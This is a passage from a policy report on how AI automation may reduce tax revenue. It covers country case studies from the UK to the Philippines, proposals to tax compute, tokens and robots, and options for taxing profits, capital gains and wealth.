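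Freezing public services doesn't help in this case. A freeze would normally narrow the gap by 1.5 points, but about 11 per cent of value added now goes to foreign owners. The state loses the 19.6 per cent capital tax it would have collected on that income and the consumption tax, at the same rate, it would have collected when the owners spent it. Each is worth about 2.2 points, so the total loss is 4.4 points, or 2.9 after subtracting the 1.5 saved by the freeze. The result is the same if services follow demand. Wages rise by 2.8 per cent, but residents earn no more from capital than before, so their total income grows by less than that and they demand hardly any more services.

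The model also assumes that residents earn nothing from investments abroad, which is too pessimistic for some countries. Dutch pension funds hold assets worth about one and a half times the country's GDP, including many American shares, and pensioners pay income tax on what the funds pay out. The Dutch treasury would therefore collect tax on some AI profits, though perhaps decades later.

A country can also earn taxable profits from AI without building the leading models. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), notes that the investment boom is lifting growth in the Asian countries that supply hardware, as well as in the United States.

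### The IMF's simulation

The IMF held a meeting in Washington on 10 and 11 December 2025 to test its thinking on AI. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the second day, when about 50 people worked through two scenarios. About 30 were IMF staff, and the others came from organisations such as Google DeepMind, RAND and the US Federal Reserve Board.

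Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and could do most mental and physical tasks by the early 2030s. They differed in how fast employers adopted it:

- In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow adoption. In 2027 investors start to doubt AI companies' optimistic projections.
- In "runaway diffusion", AI spreads quickly with few rules, and many firms operate with few or no employees.

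Six groups of seven or eight people discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing, then how governments would respond. They expected income tax receipts to weaken, even with higher wages for the people who kept their jobs. They thought higher corporate taxes would make up only part of the loss, because companies can move capital and countries compete to offer low rates. Participants expected the problem to be worse if AI spread quickly, and worst for countries that mainly buy AI services made elsewhere.

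This is informed opinion. The exercise produced no revenue figures, and its organisers chose a faster timeline than most economists expect. The Windfall Trust, which helped to develop the scenarios, also published the simulation by Ieong and colleagues, so the exercise and the simulation aren't independent evidence. But the warning about countries that import AI matches the finding in the foreign-ownership case, which different researchers reached with a different method.

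The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reports an October 2026 warning from the IMF's Georgieva that AI could tilt the economy from labour towards capital. Three days later she wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far.

One risk to indebted states, also raised at the workshop, is that investors come to expect rapid growth from AI and interest rates rise before the growth arrives. A government that owes 100 per cent of GDP would eventually pay an extra 1 per cent of GDP a year for each one-point rise in rates, slightly more than the 0.87 points that the benchmark automation scenario costs the average EU country. Barhoumi and colleagues add that current rates show little sign of such expectations.

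### The United Kingdom

The UK has most of the five features, though none in its most extreme form. It is near the top of the exposure ranking, it relies on a small group of high earners for most of its income tax, and it buys most of its AI from American companies. Even Google DeepMind, the best-known AI laboratory in London, belongs to Alphabet, which is American.

The UK's labour–capital tax gap is closer to the middle of the range. Using the OBR's effective tax rates, the gap is 19 percentage points, slightly wider than Germany's. A 4.5-point fall in the labour share, as in the EU benchmark, would reduce revenue by about 0.9 per cent of GDP, or £27 billion at today's prices. With the lower estimate of the tax rate on wages, near 40 per cent, the loss would be about £19 billion. Either loss would exceed the government's £15 billion margin against its main budget rule. However, at the pace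 of past automation, the shift would take decades, and faster economic growth could offset the loss.

The UK also sells professional services abroad. It is the second-largest exporter of services after the United States, with sales of about £500 billion in 2024. If a company in Singapore used AI instead of a London law firm, the UK would lose the tax that the firm's staff and partners paid on that work, and the saving would raise profits in Singapore. The table of destinations for a £150,000 salary omits this case, in which the UK loses all the tax and no British firm gains.

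The UK borrows in its own currency, so it can't run out of pounds to repay its debt, but investors can still demand higher interest. They did in September 2022, when the government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The Bank of England had to buy government bonds to calm the market, and the government abandoned most of the cuts within weeks.

### Ireland

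Ireland depends on profit taxes far more than most rich countries. Its corporation tax receipts grew from €4.6 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding back taxes that Apple had to pay after an EU court ruling. That was more than a quarter of all tax revenue, compared with 8 per cent of receipts in the UK. Ten companies paid more than half of the corporation tax. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, has estimated that three of them paid more than 40 per cent, which would be about 12 per cent of Ireland's tax revenue.

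AI could increase Ireland's corporate tax revenue. Many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell to European customers through Irish subsidiaries. Some of the money that German or French firms save on salaries could end up as profit in Ireland, where large multinationals pay at least 15 per cent tax. But how much profit the technology companies report there depends on where they hold their patents and software, and on American tax law, neither of which the Irish government controls.

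The same companies employ many of Ireland's best-paid office workers. If they cut staff in Dublin and also moved their profits, Ireland would lose tax on both wages and profits. Since 2024 the government has put part of the corporation tax into two savings funds, which gives it some protection. Public debt is nearly 70 per cent of modified national income, which excludes most of the multinationals' profits. As a share of GDP it is lower, about 40 per cent, because those profits inflate GDP.

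Ireland has the fifth-largest rise in the budget gap in the model, partly because multinationals' profits make its private sector look more automated than it is. It falls to fifteenth when the model uses an estimate for Ireland of how people trade off public services against private spending, instead of the same assumption for every country.

### The US federal government

The US federal government relies heavily on taxing work, but it has two advantages few other governments share. Many of the companies that would profit from replacing workers are American, and investors around the world want to hold its debt.

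Some of the profits are already arriving. American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 per cent, in the past year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026). Taxed in full at 21 per cent, that increase would bring in about $250 billion, or 5 per cent of federal revenue. The actual sum will be smaller, because companies can deduct much of what they spend on data centres and report some profits abroad.

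US federal borrowing is becoming more expensive as the debt grows. The debt is about 101 per cent of GDP, or roughly $32 trillion, so a one-point rise in interest rates would eventually cost about $320 billion a year. That is more than the $216 billion that Yale's rapid-growth scenario adds to revenue in 2030. Harris and colleagues find that economic growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable they tested, so the United States has the most to gain if AI raises growth and a great deal to lose if it doesn't.

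States that host the AI industry also risk a crash. The largest cloud companies issued less than 1 per cent of investment-grade bonds two years ago and now issue 10 per cent, according to Georgieva. They also invest in AI laboratories that then buy computing capacity from them, so a disappointment at one company could spread to the others.

### California and New York

Almost every US state must balance its operating budget, so when revenue falls, it soon has to cut services or raise taxes. Price and Suresh expect job losses to lower household spending, which would reduce both state and federal revenue.

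California gets about two-thirds of its general revenue from personal income tax, and the top 1 per cent of earners have paid roughly 40 to 50 per cent of that tax in recent years. The AI boom has added to this concentration. In 2024 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that shares given to staff at four large technology companies produced almost a tenth of the income tax that employers withheld.

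California taxes a company's profit according to the share of its sales made in the state, wherever its offices are, so hosting AI companies brings in less corporate tax than one might expect. Suppose a software firm that makes an eighth of its sales in California replaces a programmer earning $200,000 with AI at almost no cost. The programmer paid about $14,600 in state income tax at 2024 rates. California's 8.84 per cent corporate tax on an eighth of the extra profit raises about $2,200. The state recovers more only if the shareholders live in California and sell their shares or receive dividends.

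New York depends on finance in a similar way. Wall Street supplies roughly a fifth of the state's tax revenue, and the average employee of a New York City securities firm earns around $500,000 a year including bonuses. If AI makes these firms more profitable, bankers' bonuses could rise, but the state would lose tax from the analysts the firms no longer hire.

Texas and Florida have no personal income tax and rely largely on sales and property taxes. If professionals lost their jobs, these states would lose revenue more slowly than states that rely on income tax, because people's spending would fall less than their income. States in trouble could turn to Congress, which sent state and local governments $350 billion in pandemic aid in 2021, but they can't count on its help.

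### India and the Philippines

Countries that sell office services abroad face a different problem, because most of the savings from AI go to their foreign customers. Suppose a British retailer pays an Indian company £150,000 a year for software support and replaces it with AI that costs £20,000. The retailer's profit rises by £130,000, so the UK collects £32,500 more in corporation tax, and it loses no tax on the engineers' pay because they were taxed in India. India loses the tax on the company's profit, its engineers' pay and what they spend.

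India's technology industry employs nearly six million people and earned more than $220 billion from exports in 2024-25, about 6 per cent of GDP. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes many call centres, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, or 8 per cent of GDP.

India and the Philippines collect little income tax from junior staff. India charges no income tax on most incomes up to 1.2 million rupees (about $14,000), which is several times what a graduate earns in a first job at a large IT company. A Filipino call-centre worker on 30,000 pesos a month owes about 16,500 pesos a year in income tax, less than 5 per cent of pay. If the worker spends the rest, half of it on goods subject to 12 per cent VAT, the government collects another 18,400 pesos. India's income tax revenue would fall mainly if companies also cut experienced engineers and managers.

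Losing foreign currency could do more damage than losing tax revenue. Both countries use their service exports to pay for imports such as oil. If those exports fell sharply, their currencies would probably weaken and their foreign debt would become more expensive to repay. About a third of the Philippine government's debt is in foreign currencies.

There is little evidence yet of how far this has gone. According to Georgieva, IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 per cent in highly exposed occupations, while demand for workers who can use AI was growing. That research covers the whole region, not just exporters. Indian companies could also use AI to win work that clients once found too expensive to commission. If exports do shrink, India's central government has limited room to borrow more, because interest already takes more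 than a third of its revenue.

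## Taxes on compute, tokens and robots

A government that loses tax on a professional's salary could instead tax the software or machine that does the work. Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017, and in 2026 the debate moved to computing power and AI models. The investors John Arnold and Mark Cuban both suggested ways to tax AI, according to Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation, a US think tank. The economist Brian Albrecht reports in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that Korinek told the Wall Street Journal a compute tax had become a much more mainstream idea within three months.

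### What each tax charges

The proposals differ mainly in what they charge, which in turn determines who pays and which country can collect the money.

| Tax | What it charges | Who pays the government | Where the government can collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tax | Processors that a company buys or owns | The data centre's owner | Where the hardware is |
| Data-centre power tax | Electricity, per kilowatt-hour | The data centre or its electricity supplier | Where the data centre is |
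| Computing-time tax | Hours of processor use, or the number of calculations | The company that runs the processors | Usually where the data centre is |
| Token tax | The units of text a model processes, or their price | The company that sells access to the model | Where the user is |
| AI services tax | Subscriptions and other sales of AI services | The seller | Where the customer is |
| Robot tax | The price or ownership of a machine | The firm that uses it | Where the robot works |
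| Automation tax | Each task or job that a machine takes over | The employer | Where the job was |

"Compute tax" usually means one of the first three. A tax on calculations is also called a FLOP tax, after floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Whoever pays the government may pass the cost on to customers.

### Why economists advise against taxing inputs

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what households earn and buy, and should not distort firms' choice of inputs. Economists call this result production efficiency.

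Suppose an accountancy firm can prepare a set of accounts with £100 of staff time or £80 of AI, and competition keeps its price equal to its costs. A 30 per cent tax on AI raises the cost of using AI to £104, so the firm uses its staff. The client pays £100 and the government collects nothing from the tax. If the government instead puts a 25 per cent tax on the finished accounts, the firm uses AI. The client still pays £100, but £20 of it goes to the government.

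Input taxes can also accumulate along a supply chain. If a software company pays tax on its tokens and sells its product to a law firm that also pays tax on tokens, the law firm's bill to its client includes both taxes. VAT avoids this because businesses can reclaim the VAT they pay on inputs.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the result to AI. As long as people consume most of what the economy makes, they would tax AI services sold to consumers, such as chatbot subscriptions or robotic home cleaning, and exempt AI that businesses use in production. They would reserve chip and robot taxes, which discourage investment, mainly for a later stage when AI systems absorb most of the output. A law firm that replaces its junior lawyers with AI would therefore pay no AI tax, even though such decisions worry finance ministries.

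Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that markets are competitive and that people can sell their work at the going wage. Supporters of robot taxes reply that income tax and national insurance push firms towards machines. Suppose AI costing £120,000 a year replaces an adviser who costs £171,750. If the adviser finds an equally productive job at the same pay, the country gains the £51,750 that the firm saves. If the adviser stays out of work, the firm still saves £51,750, but the state loses £80,500 in tax and the country is worse off. A tax on AI could prevent the replacement in the second case, but it would also prevent it in the first.

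The proof also holds only if there are no pure profits or the government taxes them away entirely. If AI suppliers earn monopoly profits, Korinek and Lockwood would tax those profits directly.

### When a small robot tax makes sense

Production efficiency also depends on the government being able to tax every good and every kind of work at its own rate. In practice, a machinist and a manager who earn the same salary pay the same income tax. In several economic models, this restriction justifies a robot tax.

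*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) presents the best-known model of a robot tax. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but can observe only people's incomes. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, a highly paid worker can qualify by working only a few hours a week. A robot tax raises routine pay relative to non-routine pay, which makes cutting hours less attractive to highly paid workers and allows the government to redistribute more. The drawback is that firms use too few robots.

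In the model, the best tax rate on robots falls from 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018 to 2.2 per cent in the next, 0.6 per cent in the one after that, and then zero. The tax helps people who chose their occupation before robots became cheap. Once they have retired, the government would rather leave robots untaxed, so that young people have more reason to learn non-routine skills. But it would be tempted to break its promise and keep taxing robots to help whoever was then in routine work.

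The other models also produce low rates. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate that the US should tax robots at 1 to 3.7 per cent of their value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* Their paper *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* adds that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises. Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) puts the best US rate at 1.8 per cent if people can't change occupation, for a gain of about $21 per person a year, and at 0.86 per cent if they can, for a gain of about $9. In the 2023 version, the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them as they become cheaper, but the gain from treating them differently from other equipment is close to zero.

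None of these taxes is meant to replace lost revenue. Rebelo and colleagues explicitly reject that justification for a tax because automation increases total tax revenue in their model.

The models also fit professional work badly, because they justify a tax on the grounds that robots widen the pay gap between the highest-paid workers and those below them. If AI replaces solicitors and programmers while helping lower-paid staff, it narrows that gap, and the same reasoning would favour a subsidy. In Thuemmel's 2018 model, robots replace middle-income workers, which widens the pay gap above them but narrows the one below, so the best policy could in theory be a tax or a subsidy.

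### South Korea's "robot tax"

In 2018 South Korea reduced a subsidy for automation, which some newspapers described as a robot tax although it imposed no new tax. Firms could deduct part of the cost of automated equipment from their corporation tax. The reform cut this credit from 5 to 3 per cent of the cost for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 per cent for large ones, and left it at 7 per cent for small firms. A large firm buying a $100,000 robot therefore paid $2,000 more tax.

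The first chapter of Braun (2026), *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, written with four co-authors, finds that robot installations in Korean industries fell by 28 per cent relative to the same industries in Japan. That is a very large response to a cost increase of about 2 per cent, so other differences between the two countries may explain part of it. Within South Korea, firms that lost part of the credit also cut investment relative to the small firms that kept it.

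The effect on jobs is much less clear. An earlier version of the study, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the affected firms hired more people. In the 2026 version, the average effect is indistinguishable from zero, and only firms with easier access to finance hired more. Those firms also earned more from their investments afterwards, which suggests that the credit had led them to buy robots they didn't need. A separate study that Braun cites found 3.8 per cent more jobs at a group of medium-sized firms, but lower earnings per worker.

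The principle of production efficiency supports the Korean reform, because a subsidy distorts a firm's choice of inputs just as a tax does. The case for also taxing robots is weaker, and such a tax would raise very little. South Korean firms install about 31,000 industrial robots a year, and Braun puts the average price of a Korean-made one at about $22,000. Even at 5.1 per cent, the highest rate in the model by Rebelo and colleagues, a tax on those purchases would raise about $35 million a year.

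### Taxing the customers that layoffs remove

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas make a different case for taxing automation in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI reduces other firms' sales. The firm keeps all the wage savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

In the model, *N* identical firms sell in the same market. When a firm automates a job that pays *w*, the market loses

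*ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*

Here *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend in the market, and *η* is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace. The firm itself loses only *ℓ*/*N*. The right tax on each automated job is the loss it causes to the other firms:

*τ* = *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*)

Falk and Tsoukalas use illustrative values in which workers spend half their income in the market and recover 30 per cent of their lost pay, and AI costs 30 per cent of the wage. Replacing a worker on £40,000 would then save £28,000 and reduce sales by £14,000, or £2,000 for each of seven firms. The firm that automates would gain £26,000, while the seven firms together would gain £14,000. A tax of £12,000 would reduce the automating firm's gain to the same £14,000.

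Firms stop automating at some point because each further job is harder to automate, but without the tax they automate almost twice as much as they would if they decided together. Agreements between them don't work, because each firm does better by automating regardless of what the others do. A monopolist doesn't need the tax, since it bears all the lost sales itself.

In the model, a basic income doesn't solve the problem because it raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not a firm automates. A proportional tax on profits doesn't either, because the most profitable number of jobs to automate is the same before and after the tax. Retraining helps by raising *η*. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, *η* would exceed 1 and the government should subsidise automation.

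The case for the tax depends heavily on where the saved money goes. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profit in the market, and the loss of demand is smaller if they spend some. Firms also produce as much as before and sell it more cheaply, so part of their lost revenue is a saving for their customers. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they understate this kind of gain when AI also raises output. In the wider economy, spending elsewhere and lower interest rates can offset some of the lost demand, so the case for the tax is strongest during a sudden wave of layoffs.

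An annual charge of £12,000 per automated job would nearly replace the £12,900 of income tax and national insurance on a £40,000 salary. But the government would have to know how many jobs each firm had automated. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and reports of AI purchases. That might work for an established accountancy practice in the year it lays people off. A new practice that has used AI from the start has no lost jobs, so it would pay nothing and could undercut the older one.

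### The case for token taxes

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make token taxes a priority. The tax would be a percentage of what an AI company bills for the use of its model. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final consumption, and they would exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold.

They claim two advantages over other robot taxes. The first is that countries without AI companies of their own could collect the tax, because it depends on where the user is. The second is that governments could enforce it through the cloud companies that run the models, in three stages:

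1. The cloud company checks the AI company's token count from outside, without seeing how the model works.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that also fails, auditors get access to the model's inner workings.

Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages. AI companies can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some models produce reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. These problems matter less for a percentage tax than for a fixed charge, because a tax office can check sales invoices, as it does for VAT. They matter more when there is no invoice, such as when a firm runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such firms.

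They prefer a token tax to a FLOP tax because computing gets more efficient. If a model needs half as many calculations to write the same website, a FLOP tax collects half as much, although the website replaces as much human work as before. A fixed charge per token would collect the same amount. But their proposal is a percentage of the bill, so it too would collect less if the efficiency gain lowered the price.

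The proposal is to introduce the tax gradually, once AI profits become very large, to avoid discouraging innovation. Exempting business use should also limit the harm to innovation, but it makes the token tax in effect a higher rate of VAT on chatbots. The tax would miss most of the AI that replaces professionals, since employers buy it as a business input.

### The case against compute taxes

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) makes four arguments. The first is that a compute tax would raise the cost of AI and slow its spread, especially among small firms, when the United States needs faster productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects productivity to grow 1.4 per cent a year until 2035, compared with more than 3 per cent in many years of the 1960s. This is a good argument against taxing AI used in production, and the principle of production efficiency supports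 it, but it is much weaker against a tax on consumers' subscriptions.

ITIF also argues that investment would move abroad. AI companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, and the United Arab Emirates wants to become a centre for the industry. A tax on chips or electricity would encourage such moves, but a tax based on the customer's location wouldn't, because the company would owe the same tax for an American customer wherever it put its servers.

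Thirdly, ITIF argues that the tax would do little to protect revenue, since automation didn't cause the past fall in the US labour share. The income that wages lost went to housing and self-employment, while the share going to machinery and software didn't rise. But AI's effects may differ from those of past automation, and a tax can replace lost revenue without addressing the cause of the loss.

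The fourth argument is that AI is very unlikely to cause mass unemployment, because at most about 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation. But workers moving to lower-paid jobs would reduce revenue even without mass unemployment.

Opponents of compute taxes are often more open to other tax changes. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* recommends broader tax bases, including better consumption taxes, if governments need more money. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* describes taxing AI services at the point of final consumption as one of the more moderate responses, but considers any large change premature.

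### How much AI spending the UK would have to tax

If the wage share halved, the UK would lose 3.8 per cent of GDP in tax on the OBR's figures, or about £121 billion at today's prices. The next table shows how much AI spending the government would have to tax to replace that money, assuming the tax doesn't reduce the spending.

| Tax rate on AI spending | Taxable spending needed | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
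| 10% | £1,210 billion | 38% |
| 20% | £605 billion | 19% |
| 50% | £242 billion | 7.6% |
| 100% | £121 billion | 3.8% |

A tax on consumers' AI spending alone would fall far short of closing the gap. A 20 per cent tax would close it only if households spent nearly a third of their budgets on AI. If each of the UK's roughly 55 million adults paid £20 a month for a chatbot, an extra 20 per cent tax on the price before VAT would raise £2.2 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of the gap.

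Taxing business use as well would raise more, but the amount depends on what AI costs. In the OBR's scenario, employers pay 20 per cent of GDP less in wages. If they spent all of those savings on AI, a 19 per cent tax would fill the revenue gap. If they spent only a quarter, the rate would have to be 76 per cent.

In the earlier example of the £150,000 employee, if the company pays £20,000 a year for an AI agent and keeps the rest of the saving as profit, the state is £42,500 worse off. Because the company could deduct a tax on the agent from its profit, the tax would have to be about £56,700 to recover that loss, which is more than 280 per cent of the agent's price. The company would still automate the job, because the agent would cost £76,700 including tax, less than half of what the employee cost. But a hospital that used the same agent to write up doctors' notes would pay the same rate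 without having replaced anyone, and might stop using it.

A tax on data centres' electricity would have to be even steeper. UK data centres of all kinds use roughly 7.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 2.5 per cent of the country's electricity. Raising £121 billion from them would require a charge of about £16 per kilowatt-hour, about 60 times what a business typically pays for power.

### What happens as tokens get cheaper

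As tokens get cheaper, a percentage tax on each token falls with the price, while a fixed charge per token becomes a growing share of what users pay. Suppose people in a country always spend £1.1 billion a year on tokens, including tax, so they buy more as the price falls. The government can charge a tax of either 10 per cent of the price or £1 per million tokens.

| Price of a million tokens before tax | Tokens used with the 10% tax | Revenue from the 10% tax | Tokens used with the £1 charge | Revenue from the £1 charge |
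|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 100 trillion | £100 million | 100 trillion | £100 million |
| £1 | 1,000 trillion | £100 million | 550 trillion | £550 million |
| 10p | 10,000 trillion | £100 million | 1,000 trillion | £1,000 million |

The fixed charge eventually raises ten times as much, but it prevents nine-tenths of use. At the lowest price, £1 of every £1.10 that users pay is tax. AI companies would also have a strong reason to redesign their models so that each token represented more text.

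The percentage tax does little harm, but its revenue depends on how much more people buy as the price falls. If they bought only twice as many tokens each time the price fell by 90%, a tax that raised £20 million at £1 per million tokens would raise £4 million at 10p, while the lost tax on salaries would not shrink.

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes the same trade-off for AI taxes in general. A tax that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down, because one that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax.

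### When the data centres are abroad

A government can tax chips and electricity only on its own territory. If a London bank uses a model that runs in Virginia, Britain collects no power tax on that use, and raising the tax would give companies a reason to move the remaining British servers abroad.

Taxes on sales work better across borders. A foreign company that sells digital services to British consumers already has to charge UK VAT. When it sells to a British business, the business declares the VAT itself and usually reclaims it. The same system could collect a token tax from consumers, and from businesses too if the government didn't let them reclaim it.

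Some AI use would still escape the tax. A multinational could buy AI through its American parent company, and a British client could buy finished work from abroad. If the UK taxed tokens for business use at 50 per cent, a law firm in Singapore could draft a contract with untaxed AI and sell it to a client in Manchester. London firms would lose the work, and the state would lose the tax on their staff. A tax on AI used in production therefore hurts a country that exports professional services more than most, unless that country also taxes the AI used to make its imports, which would be very hard to measure.

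Other governments may also retaliate. Since April 2020 the UK has charged a 2 per cent digital services tax on what large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raised about £800 million in 2024-25. Most of the companies that pay such taxes in Europe are American, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries, such as the EU, could introduce a token tax together, because they would be harder to pressure than a single state.

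### Proposals and laws in the United States

By mid-2026, US lawmakers had made more progress on taxing data centres than on taxing AI models. Virginia's legislature approved what appears to be the country's first tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Ohio and Utah moved to limit data centres' tax breaks or attach conditions to them.

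In Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax, emphasising data centres' energy use, and Senator Mark Kelly proposed that technology firms pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Dario Amodei has discussed a token tax, which his company, Anthropic, would have to pay.

The state measures respond mainly to local costs, such as higher electricity bills, rather than to lost income tax. Faivre and Cen argue that a government should choose what to tax based on the tax's purpose. A tax on electricity encourages efficiency, while a tax on the capacity a data centre reserves encourages steadier demand. Neither tax depends on how many professionals the models replace. It is also hard to separate electricity used for AI from electricity used for a search engine whose results later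 help to train a model.

Tax bills have a political advantage in the United States because the Senate can pass them with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

Senator Ron Wyden's 2026 proposal would tax data centres' gross revenue at a low single-digit rate. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that companies would owe such a tax whether or not they could afford it. A data centre with $100 million in revenue and $2 million in profit would owe $3 million under a 3 per cent tax. Companies that can raise their prices would pass the tax on to customers, including businesses that use AI in production. A company might have to close if raising prices would drive its customers to data centres abroad.

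## Higher taxes on profits, capital gains and wealth

Governments could collect more from the companies and investors who receive the money that used to go to salaries, instead of taxing AI itself. How much revenue this would raise and how much it would discourage investment depend partly on the kind of profit AI produces.

### The normal return and economic rent

The normal return on an investment is the least that investors will accept for tying up their money. Anything above it is economic rent. Suppose investors require 5 per cent, and two companies each spend £100 million on an AI system that lasts one year. A translation company with many rivals gets back £105 million. A drug-design company with the only model of its kind gets back £125 million. Both earn a normal return of £5 million, and the drug-design company also earns £20 million of rent.

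A 25 per cent tax on all profit would leave the translation company with £3.75 million, less than its investors want, so it wouldn't buy the system. The drug-design company would keep £18.75 million and go ahead. If the government taxed only rent, it would collect £5 million from the drug-design company and nothing from the translation company, and both would invest.

A government can tax rent without measuring it, by letting companies deduct the whole cost of an investment at once (expensing) but not the interest on their loans. The state acts like a partner with a quarter share. The translation company saves £25 million in tax when it buys the system, so it puts in only £75 million. A year later it keeps £78.75 million of its £105 million, which is still a 5 per cent return. The state gives up £25 million and gets back £26.25 million, so it earns only interest. From the drug-design company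 the state gets £31.25 million, and the extra £5 million is a quarter of the rent.

If companies can deduct both an investment and the interest on the money borrowed for it, the tax subsidises the investment. If the translation company borrowed its £75 million at 5 per cent and deducted the interest, it would break even on a system that earned only 3.75 per cent. Clausing (2026), in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, points out that US law now subsidises debt-financed investment in this way, and proposes a tighter limit on interest deductions.

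Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, object to expensing because it favours machines over people. A business that buys a $500,000 machine with a ten-year loan deducts the full price immediately, but one that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years deducts the wages as it pays them. The advantage comes from the loan, since a business that pays cash for the machine also deducts the price when it spends the money. Ending the interest deduction would remove most of the bias. Wamhoff and colleagues also suggest spreading the deduction for the machine's price over its working life. This would tax the normal return too, so it would raise more money but make some investments unprofitable.

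### Whether to tax capital at all

In the mid-1980s Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately concluded that the best long-run tax rate on capital income is zero. Chamley considered taxing capital to lower taxes on work, and Judd considered taxing the owners of capital to support workers. One reason for their conclusion is that a tax on the return to saving costs people more the longer they wait to spend. Another is that a larger stock of capital raises wages.

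Their models assume flat-rate taxes, a government that always keeps its promises, and limits on lump-sum payments and consumption taxes. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that even these assumptions don't imply a zero rate. In Judd's model, whether the rate is zero depends on how readily people shift spending between years when the return on saving changes, as measured by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution.

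If the elasticity is below one, owners who expect higher taxes later save more now to protect their future spending. The government then does best by promising rising taxes, and the best long-run rate is well above zero. If the elasticity is above one, the best long-run rate does fall to zero, but possibly only after centuries of high rates. In Chamley's model, Straub and Werning found conditions under which the government should keep the tax at its legal maximum for ever. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, calls the assumption about saving behind Judd's result implicit and the alternative equally plausible. Many studies of household behaviour put the elasticity below one, although the estimates vary widely.

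The case for exempting capital also weakens if capital's share of income rises sharply. When labour receives 60 per cent of national income, an extra percentage point of tax on pay raises 0.6 per cent of national income, and one on capital income raises 0.4. If labour received 20 per cent, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.8. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), taxes on capital should become more important relative to taxes on labour even if automation stays limited. Judd's point about wages is also weaker if the new capital replaces workers instead of making them more productive.

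### Five taxes on capital

| Tax | What it charges | Revenue estimate | Main ways to avoid it | Receipts if wages fall and profits rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher corporation tax | Company profits | US: $2.2 trillion over ten years, at rates of 27 to 29.7% | Report profits abroad | Rise quickly, if the profits stay in the country |
| Capital gains taxed like wages | Gains on shares and other assets | UK: £14 billion a year, with wider reforms | Delay the sale, keep the asset until death, emigrate | Rise late and unevenly |
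| Excess-profits tax | Profit above a set return | US: $415 billion over ten years for a crude version | Report profits abroad, overstate capital | Rise fast if AI firms earn rent, otherwise barely change |
| Land tax | Land, without the buildings on it | UK: about £56 billion a year, at 1% | Dispute the valuation | Could rise or fall |
| Wealth tax | Net worth above a threshold | UK: £24 billion a year, at 2% above £10 million | Undervalue private companies, emigrate | Rise as soon as share prices do |

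Clausing proposes a US corporate rate of 27 per cent on companies with income above $5 million and 29.7 per cent above $50 million. About 2 per cent of profitable companies would pay more, but they earn about 96 per cent of taxable profits. The higher rates would raise an estimated $2.2 trillion from 2030 to 2039, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model. A stronger tax on foreign profits and the end of a subsidy for exporters would bring the total to about $4 trillion, or 0.86 per cent of GDP. These figures allow for tax avoidance but not for effects on economic growth.

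Corporation tax is the most direct way to tax income that shifts from pay to profit. The UK collects 3.4 per cent of GDP from it at a rate of 25 per cent, which implies taxable profits of about 14 per cent of GDP. If another 20 per cent of GDP moved from wages to profits, as in the OBR's scenario, the rate on all profits would have to rise by about 11 points, to 36 per cent, to recover the lost tax. This assumes that no profits leave the country.

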